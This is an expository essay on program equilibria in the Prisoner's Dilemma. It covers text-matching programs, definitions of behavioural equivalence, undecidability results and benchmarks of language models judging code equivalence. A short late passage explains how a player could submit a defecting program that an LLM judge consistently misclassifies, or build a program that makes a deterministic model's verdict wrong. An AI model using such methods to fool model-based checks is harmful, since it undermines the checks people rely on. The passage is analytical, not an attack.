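Defection is the dominant action in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so defecting is the text matcher's best response to a program that would act the same way whatever its opponent was. Against CooperateBot, for example, the text matcher defects and gets 5, the highest possible payoff. But an opponent that reads the text matcher's code may defect because it finds that the text matcher will defect.

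*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) compares the text matcher with four programs that use proofs or simulation to work out how an opponent will act. With suitable settings, any two of the four cooperate with each other, even though they work in different ways. The text matcher and the four programs defect against each other, except that one of the four still cooperates with a small probability. The text matcher's owner gets about 1 in these games, but could have got 3 by submitting any of the four programs instead.

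Treating all strangers alike can do even stranger things in other games. Take the two friends who want to spend the evening together, at the theatre or at the football. Suppose both submit Tennenholtz's general program with the theatre as the agreed choice, but one file contains an extra space. Each program then treats the other friend as a deviator and carries out the minimax punishment:

- Friend 2's program chooses the theatre with probability 1/3, so that friend 1 can expect only 2/3 at either place.
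- Friend 1's program chooses the theatre with probability 2/3, which limits friend 2 in the same way.

The friends end up in the same place only four times in nine, and each gets an average payoff of 2/3 instead of the agreed 2 and 1. Both files contain an instruction to go to the theatre, but neither program checks the other's file for it.

### Are two players with the same program one player?

Howard considers the objection that two players with the same program are effectively the same individual, so there is no real game between them. If this were right, the text matcher would show only that an individual can cooperate with itself.

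The objection fails because the players are distinct from their programs. Each player chooses a file separately and could have submitted DefectBot instead. Two players who submit the same file can still have opposing interests, for example when its terms favour one of them.

Howard replies that the programs need not be identical, because a more sophisticated version could compare only the subroutines that play the Prisoner's Dilemma. The programs could differ in everything else and keep their own records of earlier games, as long as they didn't use those records to decide whether to cooperate. Howard compares such programs to human twins, who are separate individuals despite having the same genes.

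In the chapter *Computability Restraints*, Rubinstein (1998) likewise finds nothing illogical in a player who cooperates if and only if "my opponent is like me". The rule doesn't require that the two players be the same person or that either player's choice cause the other's.

### Opponents who think differently

Binmore's complaint is harder to answer. In a passage that Barasz and colleagues quote, he argues that a player must be able to cope with opponents who reason differently, and that rational behaviour should include the ability to exploit bad play. Otherwise rational players would be like the "unlucky" bridge expert who usually loses, but insists that the play was correct and would have won if the opponents had played correctly too.

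The text matcher partly meets this standard, since it exploits CooperateBot and no opponent can exploit it. But against a text matcher with an extra space, its owner gets 1 and, like the bridge expert, can only point out that the score would have been 3 without the space.

Suppose we require only that a program's action be the best reply to its opponent's action. DefectBot meets this standard in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but Rubinstein shows that in some other games no machine can meet it against every opponent. An opposing machine can use the first machine's description to predict its action, then choose an action that makes the predicted one a mistake.

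In the Prisoner's Dilemma, no program can meet the standard of doing as well against each opponent as any program could. Take two text matchers, A and B, with different texts. A player can get 3 against A only by submitting A's exact text, and 3 against B only by submitting B's. No text is equal to both, so every program gets at most 1 against at least one of them. Even a program that could predict A's and B's behaviour perfectly could not get both to cooperate, because they compare only its text with their own.

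## What would it mean for two program strategies to behave identically?

A player who loses points because of an extra space might prefer a program that compares the two programs' behaviour instead of their text. Van der Hoek and colleagues point out that this player would first have to define "some appropriate notion of semantic equivalence". Two programs could count as behaving identically if they take the same action against every possible opponent, only in the game at hand, or only against certain opponents. Other definitions could require them to earn the same payoffs or carry out the same algorithm. Even very simple programs can be equivalent under one of these definitions and not under another.

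### The same action against every text

Let A(x) be the action program A outputs when it reads an opponent's text x. Under the definition used so far, programs A and B behave identically if A(x) = B(x) for every text x, as the two defectors described earlier do.

A behaviour matcher that used this definition, if it existed, would be safe to submit, because its opponent would cooperate whenever it did. Call the matcher s, and suppose it cooperates with an opponent t. Then t has the same behaviour as s, so they respond alike to every text, including the text of s, and t(s) = s(s). Since s has the same behaviour as itself, s(s) is C, and therefore t(s) is C too.

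Two copies of s would also be in equilibrium. If one player switches to a program with the same behaviour, both players still get 3. If the new program behaves differently, the opponent's copy of s defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. The players could add spaces or comments without losing anything, as long as the behaviour stayed the same.

The definition doesn't help text matchers, though. Let M be a text matcher, and let N be a version with an extra space, which its author has also added to the stored copy. They respond to opponents as follows:

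| Opponent's text | M's action | N's action |
|---|---|---|
| M | C | D |
| N | D | C |
| Any other text | D | D |

M and N respond differently to only two of infinitely many texts, but that is enough to make their behaviours different. A program that cooperated only with programs that behave like M would therefore defect against N. Players who don't want spaces to matter would have to submit behaviour matchers instead of text matchers.

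The definition puts M in the same class as a program that M exploits, Nakayama's self-sacrificing counterpart, K. K responds to every opponent as M does, so K, like M, cooperates when it reads M's text, but M defects when it reads K's. Two programs that compute the same function can act differently in a game because each reads the other's text, so their inputs differ.

These results also depend on whether a program's own text counts as one of its inputs. If it does, as in the original notation of van der Hoek and colleagues, a text matcher that uses the keyword `MyProgram` computes the function "C if the two inputs are equal, otherwise D". Two such text matchers with different spacing therefore have the same behaviour, although they still defect against each other.

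M and N compute different functions even under that convention. They rely on a stored copy of their own text, as Howard's program does, instead of the keyword, so they would ignore the additional input. Under that convention, whether two text matchers behave identically would therefore depend on how they access their own text. If a program's own text counts as part of the program, text matchers with different texts always behave differently.

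### The same action in fewer situations

A player might care only about the current game, and so count programs A and B as behaving identically if they make the same move against each other, that is, if A(B) = B(A). DefectBot and M meet this definition because they defect against each other, even though they respond differently to the text of M. K and M respond identically to every text but make different moves when they play each other. So acting alike in a match doesn't imply responding alike to every text, or vice versa.

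Taking the same action is a poor condition for cooperation, because two programs that defect also meet it. A program also can't follow the rule "cooperate exactly when both programs take the same action" against DefectBot, which always defects. If the program defects, the actions match, so it should have cooperated. If it cooperates, the actions differ, so it should have defected.

Another option is to compare the programs' actions against a list of opponents, such as the entrants in a tournament. If the list contains only CooperateBot and DefectBot, M, N and DefectBot behave identically, since they defect against both.

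There is no list on which M and N behave identically but DefectBot behaves differently. If the list contains either program's text, that program cooperates with it and the other defects, so M and N differ. If it contains neither, both programs defect against everything on the list, just as DefectBot does. A program that cooperated with whatever matched M's behaviour on such a list would cooperate with DefectBot and get 0.

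### The same payoffs in every encounter

Two programs could also count as equivalent if a player could replace one with the other without changing their payoff against any opponent. This definition accounts for how opponents respond to a program as well as how the program responds to them.

Let A and B be any two programs with different texts, and let R be a program that stores a copy of A's text and cooperates only with that text. R needs no self-reference, because it contains a copy of another program. If A is a text matcher, A itself can serve as R. The payoffs against R are:

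| Program submitted against R | R's action | Payoff if it cooperates | Payoff if it defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | 3 | 5 |
| B | D | 0 | 1 |

Against R, A's owner gets at least 3 and B's owner gets at most 1, whatever actions A and B take. Randomising doesn't change this, because A's expected payoff stays between 3 and 5 and B's between 0 and 1. So if players may submit programs like R, two programs that always output an action earn the same payoffs in every encounter only if their texts are identical. Even the two defectors earn different payoffs against a program that cooperates only with the shorter one's text. The shorter one earns 5 and the longer one earns 1.

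The rules could prevent this by excluding every opponent that treats two behaviourally identical programs differently. Programs with the same behaviour would then earn the same payoffs against all the remaining opponents. But the organisers would need to know which programs behave identically before deciding which opponents to permit, so they could no longer use payoffs to define identical behaviour.

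Programming-language theorists call two pieces of code observationally equivalent if replacing one with the other never changes the result of a larger program. The lecture notes *More about equality (graduate only)* describe this as the coarsest notion of equivalence. In most languages, it ignores many differences in how code is written.

Mitchell Wand's 1998 paper *The Theory of Fexprs is Trivial* showed that identical behaviour becomes an extremely strict standard in a language with fexprs. A fexpr, found in some versions of Lisp, is a procedure that receives the code of its argument instead of the argument's value. An ordinary procedure called on 1 + 2 receives the number 3, as it would for 2 + 1. A fexpr receives the expression itself, so it can return different results for the two.

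Wand extended the lambda calculus, a minimal language of functions, with fexprs and an operation that turns code back into a running program. In the resulting language, two expressions are equivalent only if they are identical apart from the names of their bound variables, which are placeholders like the x in f(x) = x + 1. A program strategy that compares strings is even stricter, because it treats programs as different even if they differ only in those names.

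John Shutt's *Explicit evaluation* (2013) gives the core of the proof. Suppose a language has a context Q (a program with a gap in it) that returns any code placed in the gap as data. Then Q returns different results for any two different expressions, so no two different expressions are equivalent. In the program game, R exposes differences in the same way, by making its action depend on the opponent's text.

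Lisp has long had a quotation operator, which also marks code as data. As Shutt explains, Albert Meyer had pointed out by 1986 that this operator need not make equivalence trivial. The programmer adds the quotation marks before the program runs, so another program can first replace each quoted expression with instructions for building it from single symbols. That method doesn't work for fexprs, which convert code into data during the computation. It also wouldn't stop R, which receives its opponent's entire text as an input.

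Wand's theorem concerns expressions that other code may inspect, so it doesn't show that all comparisons of behaviour are trivial. *Explicit evaluation* describes a different calculus, which marks the expressions that the computer should evaluate. In that calculus, two expressions can give indistinguishable results in every environment when the computer evaluates them, even if a program that reads them as data could tell them apart. Similarly, R can distinguish the texts of the two defectors, but A(x) = B(x) for every x.

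### The same algorithm

Many people would say that M and N use the same algorithm, because both compare the opponent's text with their own and cooperate if they match. This seems to be the kind of sameness a player wants, since it would include N and exclude DefectBot. But *When Are Two Algorithms the Same?* (Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich, 2008) argues that no precise definition can capture this sameness.

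They were responding to the logician Richard Shore, who had asked for a definition of "algorithm" that would allow two programs, perhaps in different languages, to express the same algorithm, and would also allow programs that compute the same function to express different ones. Their first example is Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two given numbers. Euclid repeatedly subtracted the smaller number from the larger. Modern textbooks usually divide the larger number by the smaller and continue with the remainder. For the numbers 1 and 1,000, Euclid's version needs 999 subtractions, while the modern version needs one division.

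Both versions give the same answer for every pair of positive whole numbers, and most mathematicians call both the Euclidean algorithm. One could still argue that they are different, because they take different numbers of steps and a child who can subtract but not divide could carry out only one of them. Mathematicians also use the name for a version that works on polynomials, which has different inputs and outputs. So people sometimes say that programs use the same algorithm even if they compute different functions, as M and N do.

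The answer can also depend on what someone wants the algorithm for. Blass and colleagues consider a program that has to apply one function to a string and then a second function to the result. It can store the intermediate string, which makes it fast but may take a lot of memory, or it can recompute each character of that string whenever it needs one, which saves memory but can take much longer. A programmer with plenty of time and memory could regard the difference as a detail, but one with a strict limit on either could not.

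Even one person's judgements about which algorithms are the same, made for a single purpose, may be inconsistent. Blass sorts exam papers by dividing them into small stacks, sorting each stack by inserting one paper at a time, and then merging the stacks. Slightly changing the size of the stacks hardly seems to make this a different algorithm. But if each stack contains one paper, the method is merge sort, and if one stack contains all the papers, it is insertion sort. Computer scientists usually regard these as different algorithms, although a series of small changes leads from one to the other.

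An exact definition would have to draw a line somewhere in that series. If two players drew it in different places, one program could classify the algorithms as the same and cooperate while the other classified them as different and defected, leaving the cooperator with a payoff of 0.

Confusingly, Blass and colleagues use "behavioural equivalence" for a much stricter relation than having the same input and output. It requires two algorithms to have the same possible states, the same starting states and the same next state after each step. The two versions of Euclid's method fail this test. Two programs that differ only in their variable names also fail, because the names are part of the state. Anyone who adopted this definition because text matching is too strict would still have to agree on variable names.

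### Programs that run forever, randomise or run slowly

So far, these comparisons have mostly assumed that each program quickly outputs a definite action. The definitions need further rules if programs can do otherwise:

| What must be the same | If a program never answers | If programs randomise | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action against every text | "No answer" has to count as a response | Compare the probability of cooperating with each text | Irrelevant |
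| Action in this match | There may be no action to compare | Compare either probabilities or the actions that result | Irrelevant |
| Action against listed opponents | It matters only against opponents on the list | Compare probabilities for opponents on the list | Irrelevant |
| Payoff in every encounter | It depends on the payoff the rules assign | Compare expected payoffs | Relevant only if it affects payoffs |
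| Algorithm | Two programs that never answer may still use different algorithms | People may disagree | It depends on the purpose |

If the rules assign defection to any program that fails to answer, a program that runs forever against every opponent effectively behaves the same as DefectBot. With a one-hour time limit, a text matcher that always takes two hours also defects against everyone, including its own copies.

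If programs can randomize, a definition of identical behaviour must also specify whether to compare the probabilities of their actions or the actions themselves. Two programs that each decide by tossing a fair coin have the same probability of cooperating with every opponent, but when they play each other, their actions differ half the time. They are identical under a test that compares probabilities, but the result of a test that compares actions changes from one game to the next.

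For algorithms, the question is harder to settle by convention. Blass and colleagues give the example of quicksort, which begins sorting a list by choosing one item and comparing the others with it. One version always chooses the first item, and another chooses at random. Both produce the same sorted list, but people can reasonably disagree about whether they are the same algorithm.

### When the definition refers to itself

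The most straightforward definition is that two programs behave identically if they take the same action against every opposing program text. Van der Hoek and colleagues wrote this comparison as `[[HisProgram]] == [[MyProgram]]`, but considered the operation that the double brackets denote unrealistic in a practical language. In some languages it would not be well defined.

When one behaviour matcher, s, meets another, t, whether s cooperates depends on whether the two behave identically. But the behaviour of s includes its response to t, which is what we are trying to find out. A computer that ran s on t to get the answer would never finish, because it would need the result of the run to complete it.

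Sometimes we can still work out which answers would be consistent. Take a language with only four programs:

- c always cooperates.
- d always defects.
- s cooperates exactly with programs that behave identically to s.
- t cooperates exactly with programs that behave identically to t.

Each program's behaviour is a list of four actions, one against each of c, d, s and t. The list for c is CCCC and for d it is DDDD. Since s behaves identically to itself, it cooperates with itself. It therefore differs from d, which never cooperates, so s defects against d. This means s also differs from c, which cooperates with d, so s defects against c. By the same reasoning, t cooperates with itself and defects against c and d.

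That leaves only the responses of s and t to each other. Each program cooperates with the other exactly when their behaviours are equal, so either both cooperate or both defect. We can check both possibilities:

| How s and t treat each other | Actions of s against c, d, s, t | Actions of t against c, d, s, t | Are the behaviours equal? | What the programs' rules require |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | D, D, C, C | D, D, C, C | Yes | Both cooperate |
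| Both defect | D, D, C, D | D, D, D, C | No | Both defect |

Both assignments are consistent, because s and t behave identically if they cooperate with each other and differently if they defect, so either choice is correct. The players get 3 each if the programs cooperate and 1 each if they defect, and nothing in the programs determines which happens. If they defect, s and t each cooperate only with their own text, which makes them text matchers.

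The number of possibilities grows quickly with the number of behaviour matchers in the language. Any division of the matchers into groups works if each program cooperates with the members of its own group and defects against everyone else. Two matchers then behave identically exactly when they are in the same group, so every program follows its rule. Three matchers allow five such divisions, and ten allow 115,975.

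A language designer could choose among the consistent assignments, for example by always picking the one in which all the behaviour matchers cooperate. But some languages have no consistent assignment. This happens if we replace t with a program v that cooperates only against s, and only if s behaves differently from v.

By its own rule, v defects against c, d and v. As before, s cooperates with s and defects against c and d. The remaining actions depend on whether s and v behave identically:

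| Assumption | Actions of s against c, d, s, v | Actions of v against c, d, s, v | Are the behaviours equal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| s and v behave identically | D, D, C, C | D, D, D, D | No |
| s and v behave differently | D, D, C, D | D, D, C, D | Yes |

If the behaviours are equal, s must cooperate with v and v must defect against s, which makes them different. If they are different, s must defect against v and v must cooperate with s, which makes them equal. So no assignment of behaviours satisfies the rules of both programs.

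The two languages resemble the sentences "this sentence is true", which can consistently be either true or false, and "this sentence is false", which can be neither. Each behaviour here consists of only four actions, so the trouble doesn't come from having too many programs to check. In larger languages, comparing behaviours is also undecidable in general, but that is a separate problem, since it arises even when every program has a well-defined behaviour.

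If the language contained only c, d and s, then s would have exactly one consistent behaviour, which is to cooperate with itself and defect against c and d. Adding v removes that solution, even if nobody submits v, because the behaviour of s includes its response to every permitted program. Whether a behaviour matcher is well defined can therefore depend on programs that nobody submits.

One way to avoid the circularity is to let behaviour matchers compare only programs that do not themselves compare behaviours. Then s could recognise that c and d behave differently, but it couldn't compare itself with t, or even with another copy of s. This would defeat the purpose of s, which is to cooperate with others of its kind.

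Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) avoid the "pitfalls and circularities" of conditional commitments by first defining a space of possible commitments. Their model specifies how each player's commitment responds to the others', so the outcome never depends on interpreting a circular rule. In the language with s and t, a modeller could use either of the two consistent assignments, but in the language with v, they would have to change what at least one program does.

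Circularity can also arise when players decide whether to share private information. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* studies players who can make both their actions and their disclosures depend on the other players' commitments, and the rules for these commitments have to prevent it. A program whose action depends only on what its opponent will do in the current game needs much less information than a behaviour matcher. But if two such programs each cooperate exactly when the other does, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are again both consistent.

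## Can a program check whether another behaves as it does?

A behaviour matcher must determine whether its opponent would take the same action as it does against every possible text. Van der Hoek and colleagues call this question "easily seen to be undecidable", meaning that no program that always halts can answer it correctly in every case. They omit the proof, which is short.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

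The best-known undecidable question is the halting problem, which is whether a given program will ever stop when run on a given input. If the program does stop, we can find that out by running it. But if it is still running after a year, it might stop the next day or never.

Suppose a program H always stops and correctly determines whether any program stops on any input. We could then write another program that reads a program's text and uses H to check whether that program would stop when run on its own text. The new program runs forever if H outputs "stops", and stops if H outputs "runs forever". H's output is therefore wrong when the new program is given its own text, so H cannot exist.

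Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to every question about the function a program computes, except those with the same answer for all programs. No program that always halts can answer such a question correctly for every program. One example is whether a program cooperates with DefectBot. The theorem doesn't cover whether a program's text has fewer than a hundred characters, because two programs that compute the same function can differ in length. A computer can answer that question by counting.

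Nakayama applies the theorem to the set of programs that compute the same function as a given program. No program can recognise all of them, or even print a list that eventually includes all of them and nothing else. Padding produces infinitely many equivalents, but it misses those written differently.

Rice's theorem covers all programs, including those that never halt. The rules of a program game could exclude these, so we also need to know whether a checker could be right about every program that always halts.

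### A program that no behaviour matcher judges correctly

Suppose S is an always-halting program that cooperates exactly with the programs that behave as S does. We can use S to build another program, V, which has access to its own text by Kleene's recursion theorem. When V reads an opponent's text x, it does the following:

1. Run S on V's own text.
2. If S cooperates, work out S(x) and take the opposite action.
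3. If S defects, work out S(x) and take the same action.

V always halts, because it only runs S twice and S always halts. The result of step 1 doesn't depend on x, so V either does the opposite of S against every text or copies S against every text.

| S's action when it reads V | V's behaviour | The action S's rule requires | Payoffs when S plays V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Opposite to S everywhere | Defect | S gets 0, V gets 5 |
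| Defect | Same as S everywhere | Cooperate | S gets 5, V gets 0 |

S breaks its own rule in both cases, so no such S exists. (The payoffs follow because S must cooperate with its own text.)

S can't solve the problem by running V, because V would run S again and neither would ever finish. Giving S an exception for V doesn't help either, because this makes S a new program, and we can build a new V from it.

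The same construction applies to programs that are not behaviour matchers. A text matcher defects against V because their texts differ, so V copies its behaviour and becomes one of Nakayama's self-sacrificing programs. CooperateBot cooperates with V, so V always defects and exploits it.

### A promise that every program halts

V is built from S, so one might hope that a program could at least recognise a simple behaviour, such as DefectBot's, among opponents that always halt. It can't do that either. Take any Turing machine G, with its input built in, and write a program T that does the following when it reads an opponent's text:

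1. Count the characters in the text, and call this number n.
2. Run G for n steps.
3. Cooperate if G has stopped by then, and otherwise defect.

T always halts, because it runs G for a limited number of steps. If G never stops, T defects against everyone, like DefectBot. If G stops after a thousand steps, T cooperates with every opponent whose text has at least a thousand characters. T therefore behaves like DefectBot exactly when G never stops. A program that could always tell whether T behaves like DefectBot would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

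For example, G could search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. T then behaves like DefectBot if and only if the conjecture is true.

The same construction works for any program A that always halts, not just DefectBot. We can write a version of T that checks whether G is still running after n steps. If it is, T does what A would do, and otherwise it does the opposite. This version behaves like A exactly when G never stops.

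T needs only loops that run a fixed number of times, so a language that guarantees halting by allowing no other loops can still express it. This kind of comparison is decidable only in weaker languages.

### Why a search can find differences but not confirm sameness

If two programs A and B that always halt behave differently, a computer can find this out by running both on every text in turn, shortest first. Each run finishes, so the search eventually reaches a text x for which A(x) and B(x) differ. If A and B behave identically, the search never ends, and the results so far never rule out a difference on a later text.

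No finite set of tests can confirm that two programs behave identically. Someone can always write a program that agrees with A on every text tested and does the opposite on all others. If G stops after a million steps, for example, T defects against every text of fewer than a million characters, so a tester who tries only those texts would mistake T for DefectBot.

A proof can cover infinitely many texts at once. For instance, the two defecting programs in the first section behave identically because neither contains an instruction to cooperate. But no proof system can prove every true statement that two programs behave identically without also proving false ones. If one could, a computer could simultaneously search for a proof that T behaves like DefectBot and a text on which the two differ. It would always find one or the other, and could therefore decide whether T behaves like DefectBot.

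Even where proofs exist, they can be hard to find. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) studies specifications, which are mathematical descriptions of the outputs a program should produce. Only 31.0% of the specifications that passed every test-based check also yielded a proof of equivalence. Two specifications may still be equivalent when the prover fails to find a proof.

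A search for differences also depends on both programs halting. If B has not yet answered, a tester can't tell whether it is slow or will never answer. Game organisers can't reliably screen out such programs by reading them, because whether a program always reaches a decision is also undecidable. Nakayama calls this question "very badly undecidable" and concludes that the game would need an outside umpire with abilities that no program has. Howard's time limit and Tennenholtz's loop-free language avoid the question.

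### Programs that react only to behaviour

A player might only need a program to treat behaviourally identical opponents alike, even when their texts differ by extra spaces, and not to single out one behaviour. An always-halting program can treat all behaviourally identical opponents alike only by taking the same action against every always-halting opponent.

To see why, suppose R is an always-halting program that treats behaviourally identical opponents alike, but cooperates with A and defects against B, where A and B always halt. We can write a program P that runs R on P's own text, then behaves like B if R cooperates and like A if R defects. If R cooperates with P, then P behaves like B, which R defects against. If R defects against P, then P behaves like A, which R cooperates with. In both cases, R treats two behaviourally identical programs differently, which contradicts the assumption.

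A program that follows the rule "run the opponent on DefectBot's text, and do what it does" reacts only to the opponent's behaviour, but it never answers if the opponent runs forever on that text. With a time limit, the program always answers, but it may treat a slow opponent differently from a fast one that behaves identically.

If R has to answer only when its opponent always halts, the rule about DefectBot's text is acceptable without a time limit. By the Kreisel–Lacombe–Shoenfield theorem, if R answers against every always-halting opponent and treats behaviourally identical ones alike, each of its decisions depends on only finitely many of the opponent's responses. For any always-halting opponent A, there is a finite list of texts such that R takes the same action against every always-halting program that responds to those texts as A does.

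*Computable analysis on the space of marked groups* (2021) ranks this theorem among the most important in its field. Kreisel, Lacombe and Shoenfield proved it in 1957 for functions of infinite sequences of whole numbers, and Ceitin independently proved a more general version in 1962. The theorem applies to program games because we can number all the program texts and write any behaviour as an infinite sequence of Cs and Ds.

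The theorem assumes that R must answer against every always-halting program that anyone could write, and must treat behaviourally identical programs alike. If R only has to deal with a smaller set of permitted programs, the theorem may not apply, because R might be able to use what the rules guarantee about them. Moschovakis proved a broader version in 1964, but even that doesn't apply to every mathematical space. *Computable analysis on the space of marked groups* shows that the broader version's conditions fail for the space of marked groups, which are algebraic objects, and leaves open whether its conclusion still holds there.

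When the conditions do hold, R's decision depends only on information it could have got by running a finite number of tests, even though R can read its opponent's entire source text. Infinitely many behaviours agree on any finite list of texts, so R can't be a behaviour matcher.

Opponents can also exploit R if it cooperates with some always-halting program A without checking how A responds to R's text. They can submit a program that responds as A does to every text on the relevant list and defects against all other programs. R cooperates with this program and gets 0, while its opponent gets 5.

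### What comparison costs when everything is finite

Players could avoid undecidability by using only programs that have no loops and read texts of a fixed length. Such programs have finitely many possible inputs, so a computer could in principle compare two of them on every input.

In practice, there are far too many texts to test. With an alphabet of 64 symbols, there are 64¹⁰⁰ = 2⁶⁰⁰ texts of exactly 100 characters, or about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰. A computer that tested a trillion texts per second would need more than 10¹⁶⁰ years. A hundred characters is also a tight limit, since the five-line text matcher has 75, counting spaces and line breaks.

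A cleverer method could avoid testing every text, but nobody knows one that is fast for every pair of programs. The problem is coNP-complete. The class coNP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "no" answer has short evidence that a computer can check quickly. Here, the evidence is a text on which the two programs act differently. "Complete" means that a fast method for this problem would give a fast method for every problem in coNP.

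A loop-free program can read a true or false value for each variable in a logical formula from its opponent's text, then cooperate if those values make the formula true and defect otherwise. This program behaves like DefectBot exactly if no combination of values makes the formula true. Deciding whether a formula has this property is coNP-complete, so deciding whether two loop-free programs behave the same way is at least as hard.

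This describes the hardest cases, and some kinds of programs are much easier to compare. *Peregrine* (2026) presents a checker for programs that process network packets. It treats equivalence checking as intractable in general but feasible for such heavily constrained programs. In a test on generated programs of increasing size, the time to translate a pair into logical formulas grew with the square of program size, while the time to solve the formulas grew linearly. Other kinds of network program might scale less well.

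*Octopus* (2026) presents a checker for packet parsers, which divide a packet into its fields. When the checker establishes that two parsers are equivalent, it also produces a certificate of this. It took less than half an hour on a comparison on which an earlier tool, Leapfrog, had run out of memory.

### How well language models judge equivalence

Language models can compare programs that such specialised checkers can't handle, but their answers are not guaranteed to be right. In tests from 2025 and 2026, the models did best when one program was a lightly edited copy of the other.

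*SCRBench* (Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five language models could tell if two short Python programs behave the same. The researchers created the pairs by making one to five automatic changes to a program. Some changes, such as renaming a variable, preserved the program's behaviour, while others, such as replacing plus signs with minus signs, altered it. Half of the 4,500 pairs were equivalent, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Qwen3-235B judged 99.69% of the pairs correctly, and GPT-4.1-nano 55.49%.

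A model could reach the correct verdict without finding the reason for it. Mistral-Small-24B judged 94.71% of pairs correctly but identified the change responsible for the difference in only 54.44% of the non-equivalent pairs.

The researchers could be certain only about the pairs they labelled as different, because the two programs had given different results on at least one test. They labelled a pair as equivalent if the changes were of a kind that should preserve behaviour and the new program passed all the tests, which they acknowledge does not prove equivalence.

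Models have more trouble with programs that different people wrote independently. Oza, Govil and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations*, tested models on pairs of Python solutions to programming-contest problems. GPT-5.1 recognised only 50.4% of the equivalent pairs in one sample of a thousand and 57.1% in another. The researchers read models' explanations and found that the models often mistook a difference in algorithm for a difference in behaviour. Sometimes this mistake led the models to answer "not equivalent" correctly, even though they had missed the actual error in the code.

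Li, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *EquiBench*, found a similar bias in earlier models. They tested 17 models on 2,400 pairs of programs in four languages. OpenAI's o3-mini did best overall, with 78.0% correct, but it recognised only 27.5% of the equivalent pairs among programs for graphics processors that a compiler had extensively restructured. It could also miss a small, important difference. When the researchers removed an instruction that made parallel processes wait for each other from a pair that o3-mini had correctly judged equivalent, the model still judged the programs equivalent.

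Sun, Uchôa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence*, tested how well nine models could judge whether pairs of human-written programs in C++, Java and Python were functionally equivalent. OpenAI's o4-mini performed best overall. Between the easiest and hardest contest problems, however, the share of equivalent pairs it correctly identified fell from 83.0% to 54.2%, and the share of non-equivalent pairs it wrongly labelled equivalent rose from 5.5% to 33.3%.

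Overall accuracy can hide the fact that a model gives nearly the same answer every time:

| Test | Model | Equivalent pairs recognised | Non-equivalent pairs recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited Python programs, Saghatchian and colleagues | GPT-4.1-nano | 11.64% | 99.33% |
| Restructured graphics programs, Li and colleagues | o3-mini | 27.5% | 90.5% |
| Contest solutions in Python, Oza and colleagues | GPT-5.1 | 50.4% and 57.1% | 85.2% |
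| Java and Python pairs, Sun and colleagues | o4-mini | 82% | 90% to 92% |
| Java and Python pairs, Sun and colleagues | Mistral-7B | 100% | 1% |

None of these tests includes the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better. The tests also use ordinary programs instead of program strategies, so they give only a rough idea of how well a model would do in a program game.

Suppose two players submit equivalent programs that use o4-mini to check whether the opponent's program is equivalent, and cooperate if the output is yes. If each program independently gets a yes 82% of the time, each player's expected payoff is about 2.79, close to the 3 from certain cooperation. If the model misclassifies a defecting program as equivalent 9% of the time, that program's owner has an expected payoff of only 1.36. On these figures, the model is accurate enough to support cooperation.

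But players choose which program to submit, so they can look for one that the model consistently misjudges. A player who finds a defecting program that the model always accepts gets 5. Sun and colleagues showed o4-mini 900 pairs of programs three times each, and it wrongly accepted 46 of the 540 non-equivalent pairs at least twice. Counting the equivalent pairs it wrongly rejected, it misjudged 81 pairs at least twice. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash also misjudged 24 of these, so consulting several models would not catch every error.

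A safer method is to ask a model for an input on which the programs differ, then run both programs on it, because a single confirmed difference proves that they are not equivalent. *Disproving Program Equivalence with LLMs* (2025) uses this method and gives the model the results of each attempt before it tries again. Failed attempts don't prove that the programs are equivalent, however many there are.

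Miceli-Barone, Belle and Payani (2025), in *Program Semantic Inequivalence Game with Large Language Models*, turn this search into a training game. One model writes a variant that behaves differently from the original program, and another has to find an input that reveals the difference. On variants of programs that neither model had seen in training, GPT-4o-mini succeeded 88.37% of the time before training and 91.67% afterwards. The researchers considered including equivalent variants too, but the model writing them would have had to supply machine-checkable proofs of equivalence, and most popular languages lack the formal definitions such proofs require.

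They also point out that no amount of training can produce a perfect judge, because the problem is undecidable. The argument about V also applies to a language model if it always gives the same answer to the same question and its answers have a maximum length. If programs in the game can call the model, V can get the model's verdict on V and then act so that the verdict is wrong. The argument is less straightforward if the model's answers vary, as o4-mini's did for 18% of the 900 pairs, because V and its opponent could then get different verdicts.

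## Which looser comparisons can be carried out?

A program can ignore extra spaces by deleting them from both texts before it compares them. It can ignore the choice of variable names by calling the first variable in each text v1, the second v2, and so on. If `Normalise` stands for these steps, the new rule is hardly longer than the text matcher's:

```
IF Normalise(HisProgram) == Normalise(MyProgram) THEN
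  DO(COOPERATE);
ELSE
  DO(DEFECT);
END-IF.
```

Two players who submit this program with different spacing both get 3. An opponent that passes the test contains the same instructions, so it applies the same test and cooperates too. The program defects against any other opponent, which then gets at most 1.

The rule is safe only if `Normalise` removes nothing that affects what a program does. In Python, for example, the spaces at the start of a line show which condition the line belongs to:

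```
action = "C"
if clean(opponent) != clean(me):
    log("different program")
    action = "D"
```

If the last line loses its indentation, it no longer depends on the condition, and the program always defects. If `clean` deletes every space, the two versions are identical after cleaning, so a player who submits the defecting version gets 5 against the original.

*ScratchLens* (2026) describes a checker that avoids this mistake. The checker compares programs in Scratch, a block-based language for beginners. It records the conditions that enclose each instruction, so it distinguishes "if c, set a and b" from "if c, set a; then set b". It also sorts the terms of sums, evaluates constant expressions in advance, and rewrites "change v by c" as "set v to v + c". It identifies variables by how the program uses them, so their names don't matter.

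Each such rule lets more harmless variants through, but some are always still rejected. A program that tests for a difference and puts DEFECT first needs one more rule, and a program with a different method needs many. `Normalise` is also part of the submitted text, so players who choose separately may write different versions of it, and their programs will again be incompatible.

### Comparing only part of a program

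Howard suggests comparing only the subroutine that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma. This leaves out far more, including each player's records of past games. In Howard's tournament, any data that a program stores and uses counts as part of the program, so those records could otherwise stop two text matchers from matching.

An opponent can exploit this test by including the right subroutine and ignoring its answer. Suppose the agreed subroutine is called PLAY:

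```
answer = PLAY(HisProgram);
DO(DEFECT);
```

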